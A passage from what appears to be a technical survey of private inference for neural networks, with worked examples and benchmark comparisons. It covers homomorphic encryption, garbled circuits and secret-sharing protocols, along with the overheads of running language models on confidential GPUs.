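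The second layer accounted for 711 of the 730 s. Each of its 4,075 outputs is a sum over the whole previous layer and takes 14 rotations, for a total of about 57,000. LoLa's advantage shrinks when a layer has thousands of outputs.

#### Encrypting only the last step

Brutzkus and colleagues also tried having the user do most of the computation. The user runs AlexNet, a public image network, on their own computer and encrypts only the short list of features produced near its end. The host then applies a single linear layer to the encrypted features. This took 0.16 s per image, and the model correctly classified 81.6% of photographs from a set with 101 kinds of object.

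Like TEESlice, this design leaves the public part of the model unprotected and shields only the part trained on private data. It would suit a hospital that has trained a small X-ray classifier on top of a public network and wants to let others use it without giving them a copy. It doesn't help someone whose device is too weak to run AlexNet.

### Encrypting the weights too

In all three systems the host can read the weights, so a company that rents servers would reveal its model to the servers' owner. The user does not see the weights but may learn something about the network's structure, because the encryption settings must suit the network's depth.

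Encrypting the weights too would hide them from the host, but every multiplication by a weight would then be a multiplication of two ciphertexts. If each of CryptoNets' 296,842 multiplications by a weight took as long as those in its first squaring step, one pass would take almost eight hours. The ciphertexts would also have to be larger, because more of these multiplications happen one after another. In LoLa's network for digits, which has three linear layers and two squaring steps, the chain grows from two to five.

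In 2018, Jiang, Kim, Lauter and Song found a much faster way to multiply encrypted matrices. Their system, E2DM (encrypted data and encrypted model), puts a whole matrix in one ciphertext and multiplies two such matrices with a few rotations and multiplications. For example, suppose the weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, −3), and the input matrix has two images as its columns, (4, 2) and (1, 5). The host rearranges both matrices and multiplies them slot by slot. It then shifts the rearranged matrices, multiplies them again, and adds the two products.

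| | Weights | Images | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | (2, 1), (−3, 1) | (4, 5), (2, 1) | (8, 5), (−6, 1) |
| After the shift | (1, 2), (1, −3) | (2, 1), (4, 5) | (2, 2), (4, −15) |
| Sum | | | (10, 7), (−2, −14) |

The columns of the sum, (10, −2) and (7, −14), are the correct outputs for the two images. Computing them took two multiplications of ciphertexts instead of eight ordinary multiplications. For matrices with 64 rows and columns, 64 ciphertext multiplications replace 262,144 ordinary ones.

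E2DM classified 64 MNIST images in 28.59 s, or 0.45 s per image, with both the images and the weights encrypted. Classifying a single image would still take 28.59 s.

The host can combine the weights and the input only if both are encrypted under the same key. A user who holds that key can read the weights if the host passes on the encrypted copy. Encryption therefore protects the weights only if the host and the key holder do not collude.

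### Transformers

In attention, the host must multiply ciphertexts together even when it can read the weights, because both of the matrices being multiplied come from the encrypted prompt. Softmax and the other non-linear steps need polynomials of much higher degree than a square, and every layer repeats them. The noise would overflow long before the end of the computation, so the host has to bootstrap repeatedly.

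The test case in 2025 was BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, which is small by current standards. THOR, by Moon, Yoo, Jiang and Kim, ran it on an encrypted input of 128 tokens in about ten minutes on a single GPU. NEXUS, also published that year, took 37.3 s with GPU acceleration and exchanged 164 MB with the user. Without encryption, a GPU runs the same model in milliseconds. BERT produces its output in one pass, whereas a model that writes text needs a pass for every token.

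### The lattice assumption

The user's privacy depends on nobody being able to work out the key from the pairs (a, b). This problem is called learning with errors, or Ring-LWE when a, b and the key are polynomials. In 2019 Brutzkus and colleagues rated homomorphic encryption as more secure than enclaves and multi-party computation because no efficient algorithm for the problem was known, even for a quantum computer.

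Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 weakens that argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical. The algorithm exploits the structure of polynomials that wrap around at xⁿ + 1, where n is a power of two. Faster CryptoNets and LoLa both use these polynomials.

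The published assessments focus on the US standards for encryption and signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of these standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) explains that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. The size of the numbers and of the noise also strongly affects whether an attack succeeds.

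Faster CryptoNets uses n = 8,192 and LoLa uses 16,384 for CIFAR-10, and both use larger numbers than the standards to leave room for noise. To increase security, the standards add more polynomials of the same length, whereas homomorphic schemes usually lengthen the polynomials. The new attack gains most as polynomials get longer. In its assessment, the Cryptography Incident Review Group does not estimate how much computation the attack would take for homomorphic settings, but it expects the attack to improve in the near future.

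Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, says the attack would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten systems now in use (Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption.

Anthropic found no such quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the special polynomials. Switching to unstructured lattices would slow the systems described here, because their slots come from the polynomial structure that the attack exploits. Without slots, CryptoNets could not process 4,096 images in one pass, and LoLa could not pack a layer into one ciphertext.

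*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives a faster attack on some forms of Ring-LWE that runs on ordinary computers. The attack relies on the recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The basic version assumes that the key consists only of zeros and ones, and the paper later extends it to other keys. The attack would become faster than existing ones only at astronomical sizes, and the paper does not present it as practical.

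## Gazelle and its successors: the server and the user compute together

CryptoNets and LoLa let the user go offline, but they have to replace ReLUs with polynomials and can run only a few layers. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) keeps the user online instead. The server, which owns and runs the model, computes the linear layers on ciphertexts. The user and the server then compute each ReLU together.

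### One layer of Gazelle

Take the small layer from the first section again, with input (4, 2) and weights (2, 1) and (1, −3).

1. The user encrypts (4, 2) and sends the ciphertext to the server.
2. The server multiplies it by the weights and gets an encryption of (10, −2).
3. The server adds random numbers, say (7, 9), and sends the result back. The user decrypts it and gets (17, 7), while the server keeps (−7, −9). The two lists add up to (10, −2), so each party now holds one share of the result.
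4. The two parties run a garbled circuit. It adds the shares, applies ReLU to get (10, 0), and splits this into new shares. The server picks its new share at random, say (3, 8), which leaves (7, −8) for the user.
5. The user encrypts (7, −8) and sends it to the server, which adds (3, 8). The server now has an encryption of (10, 0), the input of the next linear layer.

Gazelle does this arithmetic modulo a prime of about 20 bits.

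Step 5 produces a fresh ciphertext, so noise from one layer never reaches the next. The server also never multiplies two ciphertexts. Gazelle can therefore use polynomials with 2,048 coefficients, an eighth as many as LoLa uses for CIFAR-10, and run ordinary ReLU networks of any depth without retraining them.

Rotations are the slowest remaining operation. One took 268 µs, compared with 10 µs for a multiplication by weights. Multiplying a vector by a 128×1024 matrix one row at a time required 1,280 rotations and took 880 ms. Juvekar and colleagues grouped the weights by diagonals instead, so that each multiplication contributes to many outputs. This required 67 rotations and took 16 ms.

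### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

Andrew Yao's garbled circuits compute with single bits. The last step of a ReLU is a set of AND gates, which make each bit of the answer 1 only if the same bit of the input is 1 and the input is positive. Suppose the server holds one of a gate's input bits, a = 1, and the user holds the other, b = 1.

First, the server draws two random keys for each input and for the output, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It calls them A₀ and A₁, B₀ and B₁, and C₀ and C₁. It then encrypts the right output key under each pair of input keys:

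| a | b | Keys needed to open the row | What the row contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A₀ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 0 | 1 | A₀ and B₁ | C₀ |
| 1 | 0 | A₁ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 1 | 1 | A₁ and B₁ | C₁ |

The server shuffles the rows and sends the user only the encrypted contents, along with A₁, the key for the server's own bit. A₁ is a random string, so the user cannot tell whether it stands for 0 or 1. Once the user also has B₁, they can decrypt exactly one row, which contains C₁. In a larger circuit, C₁ is an input key for the next gate, so the user can work through thousands of gates without learning any intermediate bit. At the end, the server reveals which bits the final keys stand for. In Gazelle, those bits are the user's new share, which is random and so reveals nothing.

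The user still has to get B₁. Asking for it would reveal b to the server, and if the server sent both B₀ and B₁, the user could open two rows. Oblivious transfer solves this by letting the user receive one of two messages without the server learning which.

One version works with pairs of public keys. Let the parties calculate modulo 23, where the private key k has the public key 5ᵏ.

1. The server picks a random number, say 7.
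2. The user wants B₁ and picks the private key 3. Its public key is 5³ = 125, which is 10 modulo 23.
3. The user finds the number that gives 7 when multiplied by 10. This is 3, since 3 · 10 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23. The user sends 3 as the public key for B₀ and 10 as the public key for B₁.
4. The server checks that the two keys multiply to 7, encrypts B₀ under the first and B₁ under the second, and sends both.

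The user has the private key for 10 but not for 3, so they can decrypt only B₁. The server sees two random-looking numbers and cannot tell which one the user made first. Real systems use far larger numbers, which makes the missing private key infeasible to find. They also run only a few transfers this way, then use faster encryption to produce millions more from them.

Garbled circuits require little computation but a lot of data. In Gazelle, each ReLU takes about 5.4 KB of encrypted tables and another 1.7 KB during inference. Each ReLU needs new tables for every image, because a user with keys for two different inputs could open more than one row of a reused table.

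### Online and offline time

Juvekar and colleagues ran the server's and the user's computations on four-thread Amazon cloud machines in the same data centre, without GPUs. They give 3.6 s as the "end-to-end latency" for one CIFAR-10 photograph, but their table shows that this figure covers only the online phase.

| | Offline | Online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.34 s | 3.56 s | 12.9 s |
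| Data | 940 MB | 296 MB | 1,236 MB |

In the offline phase, the server prepares the garbled tables, which depend only on the size of the network, and sends them to the user. The user has to store almost 1 GB for each future photograph. At 100 Mbps, a typical home connection speed, sending all 1,236 MB would take about 99 s, including about 24 s for the online part.

Gazelle's advantage over CryptoNets also depends on how many images CryptoNets processes at once. On the same digit network, which uses squares instead of ReLUs and so needs no garbled circuits, Gazelle took 0.03 s and CryptoNets 297.5 s. But with a full batch, CryptoNets takes about 73 ms per image, 2.4 times as long as Gazelle, and sends less data per image, about 90 KB compared with Gazelle's 0.5 MB.

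#### Delphi: doing the linear layers in advance

Gazelle does its homomorphic encryption after the input arrives. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) moved this step to an offline phase, before the input arrives. The user picks a random mask r and sends it encrypted. The server multiplies the encrypted mask by the weights W, adds a random s, and returns the result, which the user decrypts to Wr + s. When the real input x arrives, the user sends x + r, and the server computes W(x + r) + s without any encryption.

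With the same small layer, let r = (5, 3) and s = (1, 6).

| Phase | Who | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The user ends up with Wr + s | (13, −4) + (1, 6) | (14, 2) |
| Online | The server receives x + r | (4, 2) + (5, 3) | (9, 5) |
| Online | The server computes W(x + r) + s | (23, −6) + (1, 6) | (24, 0) |

Subtracting (14, 2) from (24, 0) gives (10, −2), so the parties hold shares of the right answer. The masking is the same as in Slalom, and the online multiplication can run on a GPU.

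For ResNet-32, a deeper image classifier, Gazelle took about 82 s and 600 MB per image. Delphi's offline step reduced the wait to about 13 s and the online data to about 350 MB. Most of the remaining time and data came from the ReLUs, so Delphi also replaces some of them with squaring. In Gazelle's tests, one squaring took less than a hundredth of the online time of one ReLU. Mishra and colleagues report 22 times lower prediction latency than the best earlier work, but that improvement comes from both a new protocol and a changed network.

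The offline phase shortens the wait after the user submits an image, but the server still does one homomorphic multiplication per layer for every image, because each mask can be used for only one image. The user also has to be connected during the offline phase. As with Slalom, a user who sends images continuously would soon run out of prepared masks and have to wait for both phases.

### What each side learns

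In Gazelle the server learns the size of the image but not its contents or the answer. The user learns the answer, the number of layers and the size of each layer. The protocol hides the weights, the filter sizes and which layers are convolutions from the user. Juvekar and colleagues suggest padding the layers to hide their sizes too, which requires more computation.

These guarantees assume that both parties are *semi-honest*, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Gazelle does not enforce this. In step 5, for example, the server cannot check that the user encrypted the share that came out of the garbled circuit. A user who changes the share can feed any numbers they like into the middle of the network, which reveals far more about the model than ordinary queries do. *SIMC* (2022) cites work by Lehmkuhl and colleagues showing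 that a cheating user can extract the server's whole model, and presents a protocol that resists such users. A cheating server could also return wrong answers, because the user has no check like Slalom's.

### Larger networks and transformers

*Cheetah* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) ran ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, in under 2.5 minutes over a wide-area network. It sent 2.3 GB, about a thirteenth as much as an earlier system, CrypTFlow2. Cheetah needs no rotations because it stores numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial instead of in slots, and multiplying two polynomials already computes a convolution. However, most coefficients of the product are not needed, so the server has to send many ciphertexts that each hold few useful values.

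Sending ciphertexts became the bottleneck once the arithmetic got faster. In *OptiPrime*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Cheetah's server a hardware accelerator for homomorphic encryption, but the total time fell by a factor of only 1.37 because the remaining time went mostly into communication. For one layer of ResNet-18, Cheetah returns 256 ciphertexts. OptiPrime rearranges the coefficients so that 10 rotations pack the results into 8. It sent between 0.11 and 0.59 times as much data as Cheetah, depending on the network. With the accelerator, OptiPrime classified a full-size photograph in 2.9 s with ResNet-18 and 14.6 s with ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues simulated a local link of 384 MB/s and a wide-area link of 44 MB/s, and these times presumably belong to the faster one.

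Transformers are harder because they replace ReLU with softmax, normalisation and GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), which need many more messages. BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025, took about 8 minutes to generate one token with the 7-billion-weight language model LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors.

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for the weights and the attention multiplication, and secret sharing for the non-linear steps. Each homomorphic slot can hold a complex number, but earlier systems left one of its two parts empty when converting between ciphertexts and shares. EncFormer fills both, which halves the conversion traffic. On BERT-base (the small language model from the previous section) with a 128-token input, EncFormer took 2.1 minutes on a local network and 8.9 minutes on a slow one (100 Mbps with an 80 ms round trip). Plain inference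 on the same kind of GPU took 4.5 ms, so EncFormer was about 28,000 times slower on the local network.

Round trips matter as much as bandwidth. On another 100 Mbps link with a round trip of only 4 ms, EncFormer took 4.6 minutes. The extra 4.3 minutes on the link with the longer delay correspond to about 3,400 round trips.

*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this by encrypting much less. As in LoLa's AlexNet test, the user encrypts only the features from a public image network, and the server applies a small private layer to them. This takes a single exchange of messages and no secret sharing. With ResNet-50 as the public network, a CIFAR-10 image took 0.99 s and 10.8 MB.

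Exposing a ready-made feature extractor could make the private layer easier to copy, so Gecko sends features from about 50 levels of the public network instead of only the last. In a test with 101 kinds of object, an attacker who made 6,400 queries built a copy that was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for a copy of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Gecko itself was right 95.5% of the time, so the copy was still useful.

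| System | Network | Link | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle | Small CIFAR-10 network | Same data centre | 12.9 s | 1.24 GB |
| Cheetah | ResNet-50 | Wide-area | Under 2.5 min | 2.3 GB |
| BumbleBee | BERT-base | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms | 4.3 min | 5.8 GB |
| BumbleBee | BERT-base | 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 21.3 min | 5.8 GB |
| EncFormer | BERT-base | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms | 2.1 min | 2.2 GB |
| EncFormer | BERT-base | 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 8.9 min | 2.2 GB |
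| OptiPrime | ResNet-50, with accelerator | Local (presumably) | 14.6 s | 0.11–0.59 × Cheetah |
| Gecko | Small private layer on a public ResNet-50 | One test machine | 0.99 s | 10.8 MB |

The BERT-base figures come from Zhu and colleagues. Their data column leaves out the conversions between ciphertexts and shares, which add about 10% to EncFormer's figure.

### Which speed-ups can be compared

Ranking the systems in the table could mislead, because they differ in more than their protocols. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems for transformers to find which pairs of published results can be compared fairly. They checked eight conditions, including what the system hides, which parties must be trusted, the type of model, how far the system changes the model, which phases the reported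 time covers, and the network link.

The 62 systems form 1,891 pairs. Only 395 pairs ran comparable kinds of model, and only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, met all eight conditions. It did so because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Another 92 pairs had no outright conflict, but some of the information needed was missing. These include BOLT and BumbleBee, which researchers often compare. BOLT's paper does not specify whether its cost is an average over a batch, and BumbleBee's gives the number of message rounds only for individual components.

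Das and colleagues also looked at what produced each claimed speed-up. Better cryptography contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but in none was it the only change. Several successors of BumbleBee illustrate the problem:

- *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) reports 1.8 times lower latency than BumbleBee, but with GPU acceleration.
- *Nimbus* (2024) reports running BERT-base 2.7 to 5.9 times as fast as BumbleBee, partly by using simpler polynomials for the non-linear steps, which lowered accuracy by 0.08% on average.
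- EncFormer is on average 2.1 times as fast as BumbleBee, but Zhu and colleagues ran their own system on an Nvidia A100 GPU and copied BumbleBee's times from its paper. They also calculated their network delays from the amount of data and the number of rounds.

Copied figures can go wrong in other ways. In the EncFormer comparison, BOLT sends 63.6 GB and takes 77.9 minutes at 100 Mbps, although sending that much data one way would take about 85 minutes. Either data flowed in both directions at once, or the figures are for different links. Wei and colleagues list Cheetah at 188 s for ResNet-50 on a local network, which is longer than Huang and colleagues report for a slower wide-area one. Das and colleagues use 832 s per token for BumbleBee on LLaMA-7B, which matches an early version of the BumbleBee paper, not the 8 minutes in the published one.

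The most reliable speed comparisons come from tests in which one team ran both systems on the same machine. Yu and colleagues tested OptiPrime against Cheetah this way and found OptiPrime up to 5.7 times as fast on ordinary processors and up to 4.2 times as fast when both used the accelerator. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt EncFormer with the encryption library used by two purely homomorphic systems, THOR and Powerformer. On a local network, EncFormer was 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer, but its lead shrank on slower links.

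### Sharing the model among several servers

In all the two-party systems above, as in CryptoNets, the server can read the weights. To hide the weights too, the model owner can split them into shares and give one to each of two servers. The user can do the same with the input, so that neither server alone can read the weights or the input.

Adding shared numbers is easy, but a linear layer now has to multiply two numbers that nobody knows. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* describes the common recipe for two servers, which uses Donald Beaver's multiplication method for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the non-linear ones. Beaver's method needs shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, prepared in advance. To multiply an input x by a weight w, the servers reveal only the differences α = x − a and β = w − b, which look random because a and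 b are. The product is then

xw = c + αb + βa + αβ

For x = 4, w = 2, a = 3 and b = 5, c is 15, α is 1 and β is −3. The formula gives 15 + 5 − 9 − 3 = 8, which equals 4 × 2. Each server can calculate its share of the result by itself because α and β are public and the rest is addition.

Three servers can multiply w by x without the prepared numbers. The owner splits w into three parts, the user splits x into three parts, and each server receives two parts of each. The product wx is the sum of nine smaller products, such as w₁x₂, and at least one server holds both factors of each. Das and colleagues report that PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, took 164 s and sent 2.1 GB over a fast 20 Gbps network to generate one token with a 7-billion-weight model.

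SIGMA (2024) uses two servers with GPUs and a *dealer*, a third party that prepares random material in advance and must not collude with either server. It took 23 to 38 s per token for models with 7 to 13 billion weights, counting only the online phase. Each query also uses up 255 to 419 GB of prepared material, which would take about four to six minutes to send at 9.4 Gbps. SIGMA's 13-billion-weight model is still the largest that any of the 62 systems has run in full under conventional cryptographic protection. The largest public models have more than a trillion weights. Das and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-weight model would take PUMA about 27 minutes per token and BumbleBee more than two hours.

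In a three-server system like PUMA, any two servers together hold all the parts of the model and the input, so two operators who shared their parts could rebuild both. A company that rents all three servers from one cloud provider would therefore have no protection from that provider.

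## Confidential GPUs: the whole model in protected hardware

Unlike the systems described so far, a confidential GPU is part of the TEE. It keeps unencrypted weights and inputs in memory that the host cannot access, so it can run a whole network with ordinary arithmetic, including the attention and softmax steps that are hard to compute on masked or encrypted data. The arithmetic takes no longer than usual. Nearly all the extra time comes from sending data and commands between chips, because they must be encrypted in transit.

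Nvidia introduced this confidential computing mode with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs (the B200 and B300). The mode needs a CPU that can run a *confidential virtual machine*, using either Intel TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. This is a virtual computer with its own operating system, and the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never holds. Ordinary programs run in it unchanged.

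### Checking both chips

A protected virtual machine with an unprotected GPU would expose the weights as soon as it loaded them, so the model owner has to check both the CPU and the GPU before releasing the key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the order of events for the GPU, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks on both chips.

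1. The host switches the GPU to confidential computing mode and restarts it. From then on the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory.
2. The host starts the virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. The processor records hashes of the software as it loads.
3. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU's firmware. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties settle on a shared secret even if someone else reads all their messages. All the keys for traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU come from this secret, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.
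4. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report on itself, and a separate Intel enclave on the same computer signs it.
5. The virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU replies with a signed report that contains the number and measurements of its firmware. The signing key traces back to one that Nvidia built into the chip.
6. A verifier checks both signatures, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the GPU's certificates, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
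7. The model owner's key server sends the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU.

Schambach and colleagues found that attesting an Intel processor and an H200 GPU took 1.16 s on average over 100 runs. They ran the verifier on the same computer, so the figure excludes network delays, and they skipped one signature check because their processor was a pre-production model. Attestation normally happens once, when the virtual machine starts, so it does not slow individual requests.

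Loading the weights onto the GPU takes longer than usual. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the processor encrypts the data in software, on about one core per GPU, at roughly 10 GB per second, and that adding threads did not help. An unprotected copy can run at more than 50 GB per second. At these speeds, 100 GB of weights would take about 10 s to load instead of 2 s. The weights then stay on the GPU, so later requests do not reload them.

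### One request, step by step

1. The user's device checks the virtual machine's attestation and opens an encrypted channel that ends inside it. The host relays the messages but cannot read them.
2. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt and turns it into tokens.
3. It encrypts the tokens for the GPU and puts them in a *bounce buffer*, an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU has to collect them there because it cannot read the virtual machine's private memory.
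4. The GPU fetches the tokens, checks them and decrypts them into its protected memory.
5. The virtual machine sends the GPU encrypted commands to run the layers of the model. The GPU computes on readable numbers.
6. If the model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs exchange partial results at every layer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, but Hopper GPUs send it unencrypted.
7. The GPU encrypts the new token and returns it through the bounce buffer. The virtual machine decrypts it and sends it to the user over the encrypted channel.

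Steps 5 to 7 repeat for every token of the answer.

The copies in steps 3, 4 and 7 use AES-GCM, the same kind of encryption that SGX uses for sealing. It attaches a tag to each message, which the receiver checks to detect any change made by the host. Both sides also count the messages. If the host records message 41 and sends it again in place of message 42, the GPU tries to decrypt it as message 42 and rejects it.

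### What the host can still see

The host handles only encrypted prompts, answers and weights, so the model and the input stay hidden from it. Unlike in CryptoNets, hiding the weights as well as the input takes hardly any extra work, because the same protected memory holds both. The user receives only the answers, and attestation and the tags protect against a host that changes the software or the data. Confidential GPUs therefore meet all four goals from the first section.

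The host can still see how much data passes through and when. Users have to trust Nvidia as well as the processor maker and whoever wrote the software in the virtual machine. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

The software reads the prompts, so if the model owner supplies it, the user needs to know that it does not send the prompts to the owner. Nvidia has published a reference architecture for AI companies that want to run secret models on their customers' own servers. The arrangement is the same as MLCapsule's, but on data-centre hardware.

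Schambach and colleagues point out that attesting a virtual machine doesn't protect its data from server administrators. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running virtual machine with a standard command. This gives the administrator full access to the data there, even though the hardware and boot software passed every check. The researchers' system, EnclaveX, measures the AI program itself and releases the keys only to that program. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. EnclaveX added 0.015 s to attestation and did not measurably slow inference.

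### Twelve microseconds per command

The processor controls the GPU by submitting commands, such as "multiply these two matrices". In confidential computing mode, each submission travels over an encrypted channel to a small control processor on the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the time this adds on a server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. They ran every test with and without protection on the same machine, disks and GPUs. Protection increased the time for one submission from 3.45 µs to 15.7 µs but did not change the time spent waiting for the GPU to finish.

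Twelve microseconds sounds negligible, but one step of a language model can involve hundreds of submissions. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B on one GPU with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and a batch size of 8. It generated 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. Each step produces eight tokens, so the times per step are

8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms without protection
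8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms with protection

The difference is 2.28 ms, and the overhead factor is 1.5. Dividing 2.28 ms by the extra time per submission gives about 185 submissions per step. Asad and Grunseid say this matches the number vLLM makes, because vLLM splits each step at every attention layer.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers do not report a separate count of vLLM's submissions. In their own test program, which imitates one step of a language model with 181 commands, protection added 3.7 ms, or about 20 µs per command. They call 12 µs a minimum, and measured about 31 µs per submission with all eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Elsewhere they attribute the same slowdown in vLLM to delayed copies, a different problem. The tests clearly show that submissions add substantial delay, but not that they account for exactly 2.28 ms.

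Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a similar pattern on other GPUs. Submitting a command took 7.4 µs on a B300 without protection and 26 µs with it, a slowdown of 3.5 times, compared with about 2 times on Hopper. They work at Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference on confidential GPUs.

### Recording the step and copying in the background

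Software can avoid most of these submissions. Nvidia's programming tools let a program record a fixed sequence of commands as a *graph*, which the GPU can replay after a single submission. Asad and Grunseid ran their test program with and without a graph.

| How the program submits one step | Without protection | With protection | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
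| The whole step as one graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in every case, so the difference comes from the commands. Real serving programs often record only parts of a step, so they still make many submissions. Running vLLM with no graphs was much worse. Protection cut its throughput from 246 to 127 tokens per second, adding about 30 ms per step.

The other large delay comes from reading back each new token. A token is tiny, so encrypting it takes almost no time, but copying it can delay the next step. Normally, the program requests the copy and immediately starts preparing the next step while the GPU is still working. In confidential computing mode, the copy call does not return until the data has gone through the bounce buffer, so the program cannot prepare the next step in the meantime, and the GPU sits idle once it finishes the current one.

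Asad and Grunseid saw this effect when running Qwen3-8B on SGLang, another serving program. With 64 requests at a time, the GPU was busy 74% of the time without protection and 57% with it. The average time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, and throughput fell by 39%. The GPU's power use fell from 687 to 543 W because it spent more time waiting.

The remedy is to have a separate thread do the copy. That thread still has to wait, but the main program can keep preparing the next step. In one test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as without protection. With this change and fuller graphs, the larger model Qwen2.5-72B lost at most 0.6% of its throughput with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

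Models that never overlap their steps avoid this loss. Nemotron-3-Super, which cannot start a step before the previous one has finished, lost only 1.7 to 2.8% on SGLang without the copying fix.

Some techniques that normally speed up language models help less on protected hardware. Speculative decoding predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires more exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that turning it on raised the overhead of protection on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

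Planned hardware support for a standard called TDISP would remove the bounce buffer. The GPU could read the virtual machine's memory directly, and the hardware would encrypt the link between them. The GPU and the processor must both support the standard. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with suitable processors, but Asad and Grunseid say support was not yet available for their system in June 2026.

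### Traffic between GPUs

Bundling commands does not help with traffic between GPUs. Suppose two GPUs each hold one column of the weights in the small layer from the first section, which has weights (2, 1) and (1, −3) and input (4, 2).

| | Calculation | Partial result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 4 × (2, 1) | (8, 4) |
| GPU 2 | 2 × (1, −3) | (2, −6) |
| Sum | | (10, −2) |

Neither GPU can apply the ReLU until it has the sum, because neither partial result alone is enough to tell that the sum, −2, is negative. The GPUs therefore have to exchange data at every layer, and a larger batch means more data to encrypt.

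On Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that protection cut the speed of large transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18%. Small transfers took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs. The switch that connects GPUs can normally add up partial results as they pass through, but a Blackwell switch lies outside the protected hardware and cannot read the encrypted numbers, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves.

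Verma and Drean found that protection added 10 to 15 µs to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 µs on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt the links. They suspect that the GPU's firmware does some fixed work before every exchange. If so, faster encryption would not shorten these delays much.

Splitting the model among fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown from protection. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, on their tuned version of SGLang. Protection reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and by 1.5% on four, and four GPUs were 94% as fast as eight. The model uses only about 6 billion of its weights for each token, so it gained little from the extra GPUs.

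The loss also depends on the length of the answers. In one series of tests, it was 14% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers. The loss is larger for short answers because the GPUs exchange data for the whole prompt before they produce the first token, and then for only one token per request at a time.

### From 1% to 40%

Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 1 to 3% for a well-tuned server and at 30 to 40% for standard software. Nvidia's own tests support the lower range. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that protection lowered throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on load and prompt length, for a model with 397 billion weights on B300 GPUs, using SGLang with the copying fix. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 tests reached that.

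Other teams found larger losses. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on one B300. With standard vLLM, protection increased the time per token by about 30% to more than 100% across their tests. With Nvidia's tuned serving program, TensorRT-LLM, the increase was about 1%.

Schambach and colleagues also used TensorRT-LLM, in an early 2025 release, to run a small Llama model on an H200. They report a throughput overhead of 35 to 63%. They seem to have divided the lost throughput by the protected rate instead of the normal one, because the time between tokens rose by a similar 35 to 74%. As a share of the normal rate, the loss would be 26 to 39%. Their release may have lacked the later fixes, but the smaller model and different GPU could also explain part of the difference from Verma and Drean's 1%.

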